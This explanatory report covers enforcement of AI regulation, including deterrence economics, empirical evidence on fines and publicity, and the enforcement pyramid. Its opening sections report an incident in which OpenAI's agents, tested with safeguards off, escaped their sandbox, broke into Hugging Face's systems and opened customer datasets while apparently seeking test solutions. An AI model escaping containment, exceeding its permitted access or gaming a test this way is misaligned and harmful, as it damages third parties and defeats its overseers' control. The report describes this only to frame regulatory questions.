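# Enforcing AI regulation: sanctions, escalation and political backing

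## What is enforcement, and who can enforce rules against AI developers?

AI regulation consists of the laws and official rules that limit how companies may build, test and sell artificial intelligence. Once these rules are law, a public authority enforces them by questioning companies, investigating them, ordering changes and sometimes punishing them. Enforcement against the companies that train the most capable AI models is new. The European Union's AI Act has placed duties on these companies since August 2025, but *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) explains that the European Commission could investigate and fine them only from 2 August 2026.

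About three weeks before that date, an incident gave authorities something to investigate. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. The models worked as agents, programs that carry out long chains of actions on a computer without a person approving each one. OpenAI had turned off some of the usual safeguards to measure the models at full strength, and ran them in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no direct internet access. The agents found a way out to the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. In its first account, OpenAI (2026) concluded that they were looking for the solutions to the test, and Hugging Face's investigators came to much the same view. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the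 investigators recovered records of about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July and found that the agents had opened five customer datasets, all apparently connected with tests of this kind.

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI said on 21 July that its own models were responsible, and on 26 August it published a 37-page technical report. METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations, published a 91-page analysis the same day. OpenAI had requested the analysis and limited it to the events of 7 to 13 July, as Fortune noted in *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Authorities in Europe and the United States responded with formal questions, investigations and, in November, a lawsuit by California. They started from a weak position, because most of what outsiders knew came from the two companies or from researchers OpenAI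 had invited.

### The basic terms

Compliance means that a company does what a rule requires, whether out of fear of punishment, habit, or agreement with the rule. It is narrower than safety, since a company can obey every rule and still build something dangerous. Enforcement is everything an authority does to bring about compliance, including phone calls and meetings before anyone has proved a breach. A sanction is any penalty or restriction that an authority imposes on a company for breaking a rule. Escalation is the move to a harsher sanction when a milder one does not work.

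A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. "General-purpose AI model" is the AI Act's term for a model that can do a wide range of tasks and that other companies can build into their products. Legislators need a more precise criterion than "most capable", and so far they have mostly used the amount of computation used in training. California's 2025 law on frontier models, Senate Bill 53, applies to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations carries "systemic risk", which places it under the Act's strictest duties. Because the European threshold is ten times lower, the same model can fall under the strict European rules but not the Californian ones.

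Political backing is support for an enforcer from the people who control its powers, budget, leadership or legal mandate. Above all, that support must be strong enough to withstand a company's resistance. A minister who praises a regulator in a speech and then asks it to drop a case when the company complains has not backed it. Backing also includes routine decisions such as funding staff. The Commission proposed 38 more employees for its AI Office, which supervises providers of general-purpose models, but according to Soares those posts still depended on the EU's budget procedure for 2027.

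### What an authority can do to a company

The measures below run roughly from the mildest to the harshest.

1. A request for information is a formal demand for documents or answers. It costs the company staff time and legal fees, and it leaves the authority with written statements that it can later check against the facts.
2. A public warning costs reputation, and it tells customers, investors and other authorities where to look. An open letter can do similar work: the Pennsylvania Attorney General, in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, announced that a coalition of 15 states was demanding answers about the July break-in.
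3. A corrective order tells the company to fix something, for example to add a safeguard or repeat a test. It costs engineering work and delay.
4. A fine costs money. For providers of general-purpose models the AI Act's ceiling is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million.
5. An injunction is a court's order to do something or to stop doing it. It costs the company control over part of its own business, and disobeying it is an offence against the court.
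6. Surrender of profits, which lawyers call disgorgement, costs the company whatever the court finds it gained by the misconduct. California is asking for this as well as an injunction, as the Associated Press reported in *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).
7. Suspension or withdrawal of a product costs the revenue from it, and some of the customers will not come back.
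8. Personal or criminal liability moves the cost from the company to the people who run it, who can lose money, their careers or, after a criminal conviction, their liberty. Florida's civil suit over ChatGPT names OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant alongside the company, according to Fischer, in *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman, claiming company concealed serious risks*.

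Most cases begin with a request for information. The request is not strictly a sanction, because the authority sends it before it has found any breach. But a formal request under the AI Act must include a warning that incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers can lead to fines, as Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains.

The order is also only approximate. A fine of a few million euros is a nuisance to a frontier developer, while an injunction that stopped it from training its next model for six months could be a disaster. A measure can have broader effects than its wording suggests. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said that in practice it had to disable both for every customer, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Orders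 Anthropic to Suspend Top AI Models*.

These authorities also differ in whether they can act alone. The Commission can fine a model provider by its own decision, and the company may then challenge the fine in court. An American attorney general who wants an injunction has to persuade a judge first. Going to court first is slower and the authority may lose, but a judge's order is harder for a company to portray as a political attack.

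### Who holds these powers

No authority anywhere can use every measure on the list. The table lists six enforcers that matter for AI developers and the people each depends on for its budget, leadership or mandate.

| Enforcer | Rules it can use against an AI developer | Strongest measures | Whom it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office (EU) | The AI Act's duties on providers of general-purpose AI models | Fines; restriction or withdrawal of a model | The European Commission, to which it belongs; the EU budget |
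| US state attorneys general | State laws on consumer protection, public nuisance and AI | Through the courts: injunctions, penalties, surrender of profits | Voters, in most states; state legislatures |
| Federal Trade Commission (US) | The federal ban on unfair or deceptive business practices | Binding orders; fines mainly for breaking an earlier order or a specific rule | The president, who nominates its leaders; Congress |
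| Commerce Department (US) | Export controls on chips, software and other technology | Refusal of permission to export; fines | The president, directly |
| Data protection authorities (EU) | Privacy law, where a model's training or use involves personal data | Fines up to 4 percent of worldwide turnover; a ban on processing the data | National governments and parliaments, though EU law protects their independence |
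| Ofcom (UK) | The Online Safety Act, where AI forms part of a service that the Act covers, such as search or social media | Fines up to 10 percent of worldwide revenue; a court order to block access | Ministers, who appoint its chair; Parliament |

Of the six, only the AI Office was set up to supervise AI. It oversees the models, the AI systems that a model's own provider builds on them, and AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines, while national authorities handle other AI systems. The other five use laws that legislators mostly wrote for other purposes, which affects what they can investigate. The Federal Trade Commission, for example, can sue over unfair or deceptive practices, so its current investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic has to focus on whether the companies misled people or failed to take reasonable care. It cannot sue simply because a model was too dangerous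 to train.

An authority that relies on laws written for other purposes can still extend them considerably if it has firm support from higher in government. US export controls had for years dealt with chips and the tools behind AI, and the June order against Anthropic applied them to the use of a finished model, as LBC pointed out in *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*.

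### Testing a model is not the same as policing its maker

Several governments have set up institutes that examine advanced models for dangerous abilities, but these institutes are not regulators. The best evidence on the difference is *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the primary legal texts of nineteen countries and the European Union up to 30 July 2026. All twenty jurisdictions matter as markets or rule-makers but host no frontier developer, so the survey excludes the United States and China.

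They found 136 provisions on evaluating AI or verifying claims about it, spread over sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions. Only six are in binding law, and two of those impose a duty on the company that built the model, one in the AI Act and one in South Korea's framework law. The other 130 are in guidance, strategy documents or bills that no parliament has passed. Ninety of the 136 provisions allow or require self-assessment.

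Eleven of the jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI, but only one of these bodies, the European AI Office, can act on its own findings. The UK's AI Security Institute, probably the best known of the other ten, tests models for hacking ability and for the help they might give to someone building a weapon. It has no statutory mandate and tests what companies choose to submit. If it finds something alarming, it can publish the finding or tell ministers, but it cannot make the developer change the model. Another authority in the same country may hold powers that the evaluating body lacks. Even so, the people who know most about a model often work for a different organisation, under different laws, from the people who could sanction its developer.

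In the spring of 2026 this split also existed between countries. The British institute had tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking skills. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that the European Commission had a statute, an AI Office and "four to five meetings" with Anthropic, but no access to the model. The comparison is a little unfair to the Commission, because its enforcement powers had not yet begun. Since August it has been able to evaluate a model itself when the documents a company supplies are not enough. Still, a developer may well give access more readily to an institute that cannot punish it. If so, institutes given the power to fine would lose some of the cooperation they now get.

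Schwab and colleagues' headline result needs two qualifications. They built their categories partly from the AI Act, which, as they acknowledge, made the EU likely to score well. More important here, they recorded the powers each body holds on paper, but not whether it has the staff, money or skill to use them. One of their interviews suggests that formal powers can also understate a body's influence. A Japanese expert told them that companies there read a ministry's non-binding guidance as "obey", and gave the screening of telecommunications suppliers as an example. If so, a ministry with no formal sanctions can get more compliance than a regulator that can impose large fines but that nobody expects to do so.

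### Why a power might go unused

An authority with the legal power to sanction a frontier developer may still not use it. The law may not cover the developer's conduct. For example, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported doubt about whether the AI Act covers models that escape during testing. The authority may also lack evidence, or staff who can interpret it. Or it may lack political backing. The strongest sanctions provoke a conflict with a rich company, and perhaps with the government of its home country, which an enforcer can win only if its own political leaders support it.

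More staff and clearer statutes would fix the first kind of weakness but do little for the second. Stronger political backing might fix the second, but leaders who can press an enforcer to act can also direct it against a company they dislike. Anthropic was in open dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models when the June order arrived. The company said that government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and that the order did not meet that standard.

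An enforcement power can also work without being used. If a company obeys because it expects a heavy fine, the authority never has to impose the fine, and from outside this looks the same as an authority too timid to act. Telling the two apart requires understanding when the threat of a penalty works.

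## When does the prospect of a penalty change what a company does?

Economists who study enforcement usually treat a breach of the law as a gamble. The company gains from breaking the rule and pays a penalty only if an authority finds out and wins the case. In *Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974, first published in 1968), the University of Chicago economist Gary Becker assumed that a person commits an offence if the expected benefit is greater than what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. People may therefore offend because their costs and benefits differ from other people's, even if their motives do not. He meant the theory to cover tax evasion and white-collar crime as well as burglary, and later writers have applied it to companies.

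### Becker's condition

For a company that cares only about its average profit, the theory reduces to one line. A penalty deters if

*p* × *F* > *G*

where *p* is the probability that the company will have to pay, *F* is the size of the penalty and *G* is the gain from the breach. Dividing both sides by *p* shows how large the penalty has to be: more than *G*/*p*. A company that expects one breach in ten to end in punishment will not stop for a penalty of less than ten times the gain.

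This is also why forcing a company to surrender its profit from a violation cannot deter on its own. If the company keeps the profit when it isn't caught and only returns it when it is, breaking the rule still pays on average.

Only the product of *p* and *F* matters here, so an authority can lower one if it raises the other. Detection requires spending on inspectors and courts, while a fine only moves money from the offender to the state. Becker concluded that the cheapest policy towards offenders of this kind is to catch very few of them and fine those few enormously. But he acknowledged that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when the punishment is very harsh. A regulator may hesitate for the same reason, and then raising *F* lowers *p*.

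A 10 percent rise in the probability of punishment deters as much as a 10 percent rise in the penalty only if the offender is indifferent to risk. The rise in probability deters more if the offender enjoys risk, and less if the offender dislikes it. Becker cited American data on seven felonies in which the probability had the larger effect, but these were crimes like robbery and car theft, so they are a poor guide to how a company's board makes decisions.

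### A worked example

Suppose a hypothetical frontier developer's revenue is running at $40 billion a year, up from a turnover of $20 billion in the last financial year. A rule requires it to complete a safety test before releasing a new model, and skipping the test would bring the release forward by four weeks. Four weeks of revenue come to about $3.08 billion. If the early release is worth 5 percent of that, the company gains about $154 million by skipping the test.

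The AI Act's ceiling of 3 percent of turnover limits the fine to $600 million. Because the breach is worth $154 million to the company, that fine deters the company only if it thinks punishment is at least 26 percent likely. If it thinks the likelihood is 10 percent, the fine would have to be $1.54 billion, or 7.7 percent of turnover, which is more than twice what the Act allows. A maximum of $1 million for one violation, as in California's Senate Bill 53, could not deter this breach even if punishment were certain, because the company would still come out $153 million ahead.

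The weakest assumption is the 5 percent. The result depends heavily on how much a four-week lead over a rival is worth to a company, and nobody outside the company knows that.

| Value of early release, as a share of four weeks' revenue | Gain | Likelihood at which a $600 million fine deters | Fine needed if punishment is 10% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $31 million | 5% | $308 million (1.5% of turnover) |
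| 5% | $154 million | 26% | $1.54 billion (7.7%) |
| 10% | $308 million | 51% | $3.08 billion (15.4%) |
| 20% | $615 million | None | $6.15 billion (30.8%) |

In the last row the gain is larger than the biggest fine the law permits, so the company would break the rule even if it knew the Commission would catch it.

Some of the other assumptions make the threat look stronger than it is. Authorities seldom impose the maximum fine, and a fine of half that amount would have to be 51 percent likely to deter the company in the 5 percent case. Other assumptions make the threat look weaker. If the Commission calculated the fine on a later year's turnover of $40 billion, the maximum would double and the required likelihood would fall to 13 percent. The example also counts only the fine. *Predictable Punishments* (2020), a law review article on uncertain sanctions, cites evidence that most of the harm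 to a penalised corporation comes from lost reputation among customers and business partners. A reputational loss as large as the fine would also lower the required likelihood to 13 percent.

### Delay, uncertainty and the people who decide

Becker's condition does not account for delay. A company that prefers money now to money later will discount a fine that arrives after a long investigation and an appeal. If the developer in the example expects to pay in three years and discounts at 15 percent a year, the $600 million fine is equivalent to about $395 million today. The likelihood of a fine needed to deter the developer then rises from 26 to 39 percent.

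The probability in the condition is also the company's own estimate, which may be wrong. Donald Langevoort, a law professor at Georgetown University, argues in The Regulatory Review's *Self-Deception and Regulatory Compliance* that large firms tend to underestimate it. When enforcement is lax, overconfident managers take risks that pay off, win promotion and then encourage others to do the same. Firms also reinterpret the rules to suit themselves. Langevoort says people at Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001 after an accounting fraud, believed that accounting standards were archaic, which made evading them seem harmless or even good. A company could treat a safety rule the same way if its engineers think the rule is badly drafted.

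Uncertainty about the size of a fine can also deter companies. A cautious board that cannot tell whether a fine will be $10 million or $600 million may stay well within the rules. This follows from Becker's point about risk, and it means that vague threats work best on companies already inclined to be careful.

The condition also treats the company as one person, although the people who make the decision are not the ones who pay the fine. A manager whose bonus depends on the release date collects it this year. Shareholders pay the fine some years later, when the manager may be working for a competitor. A larger *F* does little to change that manager's mind unless the company passes some of the cost on to the manager.

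Columbia law professor John Coffee argued in *No Soul to Damn* (1981) that the law has to punish the firm as well as the individual who made the decision. Coffee (2022) explained why neither target is satisfactory. Holding executives liable for what their subordinates do runs against the American legal tradition. Making shareholders pay has been normal for over a century, but limited liability means they can lose no more than they invested.

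Nobody knows how many breaches go undetected, so it is hard to measure how far actual penalties fall short. Langevoort cites an estimate that sanctions under the US law against bribing foreign officials may be only a ninth of what they should be at current rates of detection. Admati, Pfleiderer and Atkinson (2026) consider weak enforcement and insufficient deterrence common when the offender is a corporation. Braithwaite (2022) accepts other scholars' conclusion that deterrence is close to zero when detection is rare and the expected punishment is small compared with the expected benefit.

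### The deterrence trap

Becker's cheap policy of rare but enormous fines works only if companies can pay them. Coffee's 1981 article introduced the term "deterrence trap" for cases where a company cannot. If a firm worth $50 million can make $10 million by breaking a rule, with a 10 percent chance of punishment, the fine would have to exceed $100 million to deter it. But the firm has only $50 million to lose, so its expected loss can never be more than $5 million, half of what it stands to gain. A fine close to that limit may also bankrupt the firm and put employees who had no part in the offence out of work.

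A statutory cap limits deterrence in the same way as a firm's inability to pay, so the problem also applies to a frontier developer with tens of billions in revenue, which could pay far more than $50 million. In both cases, the largest possible penalty deters a violation only if the probability of punishment is greater than the gain divided by that penalty. The developer in the worked example could afford the $1.54 billion penalty that would deter it at a 10 percent likelihood of punishment, but the Commission has no power to demand that much.

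A legislature can raise a statutory cap on fines by amending the law, but an authority cannot collect more than a company has. Compulsory insurance could increase what a poor company can pay, but it would not raise the statutory cap. A cap set as a percentage of turnover rises with the company's turnover, whereas a fixed cap such as $1 million matters less to a company as it grows.

A third version concerns companies that can afford large fines and face no low cap on them. Nick Werle's *Prosecuting Corporate Crime when Firms Are Too Big to Jail* describes corporations so large or important to the economy that the government cannot credibly threaten them with a sufficient criminal sanction. Fines alone deter these companies less, and he argues that prosecutors need to charge the responsible individuals and force changes in how the company works, which they often cannot do. Christine Parker,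 a scholar of regulation, built on Coffee's trap to describe a political one, in which a regulator lacks the support to condemn a company at all.

Coffee looked for penalties that would avoid the limits of cash fines. One was the "equity fine", under which a convicted company issues new shares and gives them to the state. This draws on the whole value of the company and dilutes its executives' shares, so it also penalises the people who make the company's decisions. For a frontier developer that investors value at many times its revenue, an equity fine could be much heavier than a fine set as a percentage of turnover. The AI Act does not provide for equity fines. Coffee also considered adverse publicity, closer coordination between public authorities and private lawsuits, and corporate probation, in which a court supervises the company for a period.

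An authority can also raise the probability of punishment instead of the fine. In the example, persuading the company that punishment is 26 percent likely instead of 10 percent would have the same effect as raising the fine from $600 million to $1.54 billion. The best evidence on whether real companies respond this way comes from industries that have little in common with AI.

### Evidence from fines, inspections and publicity

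In *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (2005), the economists Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward studied 217 large American pulp, paper and paperboard mills in 23 state jurisdictions. The mills had to measure two kinds of water pollution and report the results every month, so the economists could see violations even when no inspector had visited. Between 1988 and 1996, the authorities carried out 2,132 inspections and recorded 423 violations, but imposed only 24 fines, averaging $48,000. They also took 44 milder formal steps, such as notices of noncompliance.

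One additional fine reduced violations across the state by about two-thirds in the following year. Nearly all of this reduction came from mills learning that the regulator was willing to fine. This reputation effect alone reduced violations by 64 percent in the first year and 27 percent in the second. The fined mill improved hardly more than its neighbours. An extra inspection had a much smaller effect than an extra fine, and the milder formal steps had no detectable effect.

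In Becker's terms, the fines worked mainly by raising the other mills' estimate of *p*, the probability of being punished. A $48,000 penalty is small for a large paper mill, and making a fine 1 percent larger lowered violations by only a further 0.11 percent. But fines were so rare that every manager in the state learned something new about the risk from a single one.

The study's findings about fines rest on only 24 fines, from eight of the 23 authorities. The authorities did not impose them at random, and a state that began to fine mills may have become stricter in other ways that the data do not record. The mills also reported their own pollution. Shimshack and Ward checked whether reported pollution changed when an inspector was present and found no sign that it did. A simple comparison without statistical controls gave a similar result, with violation rates 62 percent lower in the year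 after a fine than in other years.

Publicity can spread the effect of a penalty. In 2009 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) began to send a press release to local newspapers and trade journals whenever the penalties from an inspection passed a threshold of $40,000 or, in some regions, $45,000. One release reported penalties of $73,275 at a poultry plant in Gainesville, Georgia, and the local newspaper ran the story the same day. Because employers did not know about the threshold, Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, could compare the areas around workplaces with penalties just below it and just above it. The two groups were much alike apart from the publicity, so the comparison comes close to an experiment.

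After an OSHA press release, other workplaces in the same sector and within five kilometres had 73 percent fewer violations, and also fewer injuries. Johnson calculated that OSHA would need 210 additional inspections to achieve the same effect. That figure deserves less weight than the drop in violations, because Johnson's 2017 draft had put it at "at least 40". His data also lacked violations at workplaces that OSHA did not inspect, a gap that the paper mill data did not have.

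The effect appeared only where trade unions were strong. The American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020), a summary of the article with an interview, explains that bad publicity gives workers more leverage, which unions help them use. If so, employers mostly feared their own staff, and the press release worked because staff learned from it what the inspectors had found.

Reviews of the wider literature offer weaker evidence that punishment deters. *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016) combined 80 effect sizes from 58 studies of corporate crime and sorted the measures into laws, punitive sanctions, regulatory policy (which includes inspections) and combinations of measures. Among the measures used alone, only regulatory policy had a significant deterrent effect on companies, and that result varied with the type of study. Combinations had a consistent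 effect on both companies and individuals.

*Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014), an earlier review by the same team, found that punitive sanctions tended to reduce offending, but few of the effects were statistically significant. The less rigorous studies reported stronger effects, which suggests that part of the apparent deterrence comes from poor research design. The International Initiative for Impact Evaluation, which grades research reviews, has low confidence in the review by Schell-Busey and colleagues and high confidence in the one by Simpson and colleagues. The more favourable result, about combinations, is therefore less secure. John Braithwaite, a criminologist whose own theory recommends combining measures, praised the 2016 analysis in *In Search of Donald Campbell* (Braithwaite, 2016) but also noted the limits of most of its tests.

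The reviews make it unwise to base a policy on the striking result of the paper mill study alone, but they do not quite contradict it. If a fine works mainly by changing what other companies expect, research that follows only the punished company will miss most of the effect.

American enforcement against corporations has moved some way towards Becker's cheap policy. *Building Better Compliance*, an essay in the Texas Law Review, discusses research by Dorothy Lund and Natasha Sarin, who found that since the early 2000s federal agencies had brought fewer cases against corporations and individuals but obtained larger fines. Lund and Sarin estimated misconduct from banks' reports of suspicious transactions, consumer complaints and whistleblower tips. Their results suggest that deterrence is still too weak and that larger fines alone will not fix it. These measures are indirect, since complaints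 can also rise because complaining has become easier, but the results agree with those of the reviews.

### What carries over to frontier developers

The finding most likely to carry over to AI is that companies learn from what happens to others. Only a handful of companies train the most capable models, and their lawyers would study any fine under the AI Act within hours, so the first few cases may strongly influence what the whole industry expects. Those cases could also weaken deterrence. Shimshack and Ward assumed that mills lower their estimate of the risk when they see violations go unpunished, and a first case that collapsed in court would presumably have the same effect on AI developers. Shimshack (2017) notes that the spillover from enforcement can be negative as well as positive. A long case against one developer might reassure its rivals if they concluded that the AI Office had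 no staff left to pursue them.

The size of the fines in the paper mill study does not carry over to AI companies. A mill that exceeded its permit saved some money on treating waste water and perhaps produced a little more paper, and a credible threat of $48,000 was apparently enough to deter that. The gain in the worked example is over 3,000 times that amount, so the study is not evidence that a token fine would deter a company racing to release its next model.

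Delay may matter less than the arithmetic suggests. Fines on the paper mills came more than five months after the violation on average, and they still worked. But frontier developers change faster than paper mills, so after a three-year case the model in question might no longer be on sale and the managers responsible might have changed jobs. An order that takes effect during the investigation would avoid part of this problem.

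The effect of publicity is harder to judge. Journalists already cover the large AI companies closely, so an official announcement would add less than it did for a poultry plant in Georgia. These companies also mostly lack the strong unions on which Johnson's result depended. Their researchers may have comparable leverage, because they are few and competitors want to hire them. Johnson mentioned Google employees who used social media to expose their employer's practices. No study has tested whether this kind of pressure from employees can take the place of a union.

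The largest difference is in how an authority finds out about a breach. A paper mill measures its discharge and compares the result with the limit in its permit, but no comparable instrument exists for an AI laboratory. If a developer skips a test, runs an experiment with weaker safeguards than it promised, or decides that an incident is too minor to report, the evidence is in its own logs and its staff's memories. Hugging Face noticed the July break-in because it was the victim. If the agents had reached the internet without harming anyone, outsiders might never have heard of it. According to *Building Better Compliance*, resistance is likely to be higher when violations are hard to detect and the rules are expensive to follow, and both conditions apply to safety rules for frontier developers.

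One remedy is to make companies report on themselves, as the mills did. Shimshack and Ward thought the mills' reports were honest partly because employees could go to jail for deliberate misreporting. The penalty for polluting the river was a modest fine on the company. The AI Act fines companies for misleading answers but does not threaten employees with prison.

Leniency for companies that confess is the gentler alternative, and it works only if the ordinary penalty already deters. Suppose the developer in the worked example has skipped its test and expects a 10 percent chance of a $600 million fine. Silence costs it $60 million on average, so it will confess only if confessing costs less than that. But it gained $154 million from the breach, so it expects to profit either way. Pfleiderer makes the same point about taxes in Stanford Graduate School of Business' *When “Good” Corporate Governance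 Creates Incentives for Bad Behavior*: if people who owned up to tax fraud paid a fine smaller than the tax they owed, the authorities would detect more fraud, but people would also commit more of it. He and his co-authors want more research into ways of encouraging employees to report misconduct. In an AI laboratory, employees may be the only people outside management who know about a skipped test.

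## How do regulators choose between persuasion and punishment?

A regulator that supervises a handful of frontier developers deals with the same companies year after year. It can insist on strict compliance with every rule and penalise each breach, or it can explain what it wants, overlook trivial breaches and give companies time to fix serious ones. Scholz (1984), in *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement*, called the strict approach deterrence and the flexible approach cooperation, and worked out when a regulator can safely cooperate.

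Flexibility has advantages because no rule fits every factory. One California manufacturer persuaded its local air pollution agency that switching to a thicker oil would cut emissions more than the scrubber the law required, and saved millions of dollars. In another district, a company and its agency fought over a similar rule for years. The company eventually installed the smallest scrubber the law allowed and ran it as inefficiently as it could. Scholz roughly estimated that pollution fell by 100 tons a year at a cost of $2 million in the cooperative case, and by 75 tons a year at more than $3 million in the other.

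A company may take advantage of an inspector's trust. Many OSHA inspectors told researchers that a company they had come to trust had duped them at least once.

### The enforcement game

Scholz treated enforcement as a prisoner's dilemma, a problem in game theory in which each side gains by betraying the other but both lose if both do it. The company can comply or cheat, the regulator can cooperate or punish, and each chooses without knowing what the other will do. With the payoffs that textbooks often use, the possible results are:

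| | Regulator cooperates | Regulator punishes |
|---|---|---|
| **Company complies** | 3 each | Company 0, regulator 5 |
| **Company cheats** | Company 5, regulator 0 | 1 each |

In Scholz's example, the regulator gets its 5 when a company changes its production method in good faith and the regulator then makes it install the scrubber as well. The regulator gets two reductions in pollution, and the company pays for both.

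If a regulator and a company meet only once, the company does better by cheating, whatever the regulator does. Its payoff is 5 instead of 3 if the regulator cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the regulator punishes. The regulator likewise does better by punishing, so each gets 1 when both could have had 3.

Repeated meetings change this, because each side can respond to what the other did last time. Under a strategy called tit-for-tat, the regulator cooperates in the first round and then copies the company's previous move, punishing after a breach and cooperating again once the company has complied. Tit-for-tat had done consistently well in computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran between strategies submitted by game theorists. Scholz thought regulators could use it because it is simple enough for a company to recognise.

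The result depends on how much the company cares about the next round. If *w* is the weight it gives to that round, a company with a *w* of 0.8 values a payoff in the next round at 80 percent of the same payoff now. Facing a tit-for-tat regulator, it can expect these totals:

- if it always complies, 3 + 3*w* + 3*w*² + … = 3/(1 − *w*)
- if it always cheats, 5 + *w* + *w*² + … = 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*)
- if it cheats every other round, 5 + 0 + 5*w*² + 0 + … = 5/(1 − *w*²)

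| Weight on the next round | Always complies | Always cheats | Cheats every other round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.7 |
| 0.6 | 7.5 | 6.5 | 7.8 |
| 2/3 | 9.0 | 7.0 | 9.0 |
| 0.8 | 15.0 | 9.0 | 13.9 |

At a weight of two thirds, a company does as well by complying as by cheating every other round, and at higher weights complying is better than either way of cheating. Scholz used a result of Axelrod's to show that no other strategy can then beat compliance either. Because the payoffs are symmetrical, the regulator also needs a weight of at least two thirds. The hardest company to deter is one that cheats, accepts its punishment, and cheats again as soon as the regulator forgives it.

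Scholz put the weight for an average industrial company at about 0.8 a year, well above the level needed to keep it complying. But the weight also depends on how likely the company thinks another round is. Suppose a frontier developer sees a one in four chance that, within a year, legislators will repeal the rule or a rival will win the market. Its weight would fall to 0.6, and it would do better by cheating every other round.

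Now suppose that the regulator cannot punish and has to cooperate whatever the company does. Compliance still brings the company 3 points a round, but cheating brings 5 in every round. The totals are 3/(1 − *w*) for complying and 5/(1 − *w*) for cheating, so cheating is better at any weight. A company that cares more about the future is even more tempted to cheat, because it counts more of the future gains. Cheating is worth 4 points more than complying at a weight of 0.5 and 10 points more at 0.8.

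Most real regulators punish some breaches and not others. If a breach leads to punishment in the next round with probability *q*, the company does best by complying only when *q* × *w* is at least two thirds. At a weight of 0.8, *q* must be at least 83 percent. A harsher punishment lowers the required probability, much as in Becker's condition. If punishment takes 10 more points from the company, a probability of about 19 percent is enough at the same weight.

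Anything that makes punishment less likely weakens compliance, even if a company never tests the regulator's resolve. According to Scholz, companies have more incentive to evade the rules when prosecutors are lax, courts are lenient or politicians might intervene to help them.

He also assumed that each side knows by the end of a round what the other did. This is doubtful for an AI laboratory, where a regulator may learn of a skipped test years later or never. A regulator may also mistake an accident for deliberate cheating and punish it. If the company, like the regulator, plays tit-for-tat, it will retaliate in the next round, just after the regulator has forgiven it. The two then take turns punishing each other, and each averages 2.5 points a round instead of 3. An accidental breach by an AI agent could easily start such a cycle, which is a good reason to ask for an explanation before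 imposing a penalty.

### Responsive regulation and the pyramid

Scholz assumes that a company cares only about money. John Braithwaite, who had interviewed executives and watched inspections in coal mining, pharmaceuticals and nursing homes, thought this was only partly true. Some nursing home managers did expensive things for their residents even though they knew nobody would penalise them otherwise. Others cut every corner they could, and many did both at different times.

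In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Braithwaite and the legal scholar Ian Ayres concluded that tit-for-tat suits both companies that try to do the right thing and companies that don't. They argued that a regulator which starts with punishment insults people who were trying to comply, and that those people respond by fighting it. A regulator that only ever persuades will lose to the companies that were never trying. They cited an estimate by Chester Bowles, based on his experience at the American price control office during the Second World War, that 20 percent of firms would obey any rule, 5 percent would try to evade it, and the other 75 percent would obey as long as the threat to the 5 percent was credible. These figures are one official's impressions, but the argument depends only on the group that obeys conditionally being large.

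Persuasion also takes fewer resources. In Ayres and Braithwaite's example, a mining inspectorate that prosecutes first spends more time in court than in the mines. They thought persuasion was especially necessary where technology changes too quickly for detailed rules to keep up, and frontier AI is an obvious case.

Friendly inspectors also learn more. Braithwaite often saw a mine's safety director take the inspector aside, describe a danger that head office had refused to pay to fix, and point to the files that proved it. An AI laboratory's employees might do the same if they know it skipped a test. But Ayres and Braithwaite thought people inform partly because they fear punishment themselves, so an agency that never punishes gives them less reason to talk.

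Their enforcement pyramid arranges sanctions so that the regulator uses the mildest most often and the harshest least. The example in the book has six levels. For a developer that has failed to run a required safety test, they might work like this:

1. Persuasion: an official asks why the test is missing and agrees a date for it.
2. Warning letter: the regulator sets out the breach in writing and says what will follow.
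3. Civil penalty: the developer pays a fine.
4. Criminal prosecution: the developer, or the managers responsible, stand trial.
5. Temporary suspension: the developer has to stop offering the model until it has run the test.
6. Permanent loss of its licence: the developer has to leave the business.

Ayres and Braithwaite did not intend every regulator to use these six levels. The AI Act, for example, does not license developers, so its nearest equivalent to the top level is withdrawing a model from the market.

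The levels depend on one another. A regulator whose only real power is to take a television station off the air will almost never use it, because the public would find that outrageous for anything but an extraordinary offence. The station knows this, so it can ignore the threat. In the game, the punishment is enormous but *q* is close to zero. Intermediate sanctions give the regulator a penalty it would plausibly use for an ordinary breach.

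If a regulator's harshest sanction is a fine that a company can easily afford, the company can refuse every earlier request and then pay. Delay is often profitable too, since a company that negotiates for a year postpones its costs and may win concessions. It has a reason to settle early only if each refusal brings a harsher response. Ayres and Braithwaite therefore predicted that a regulator with a more severe final sanction would settle more cases by persuasion, provided that it could also escalate to that sanction step by step.

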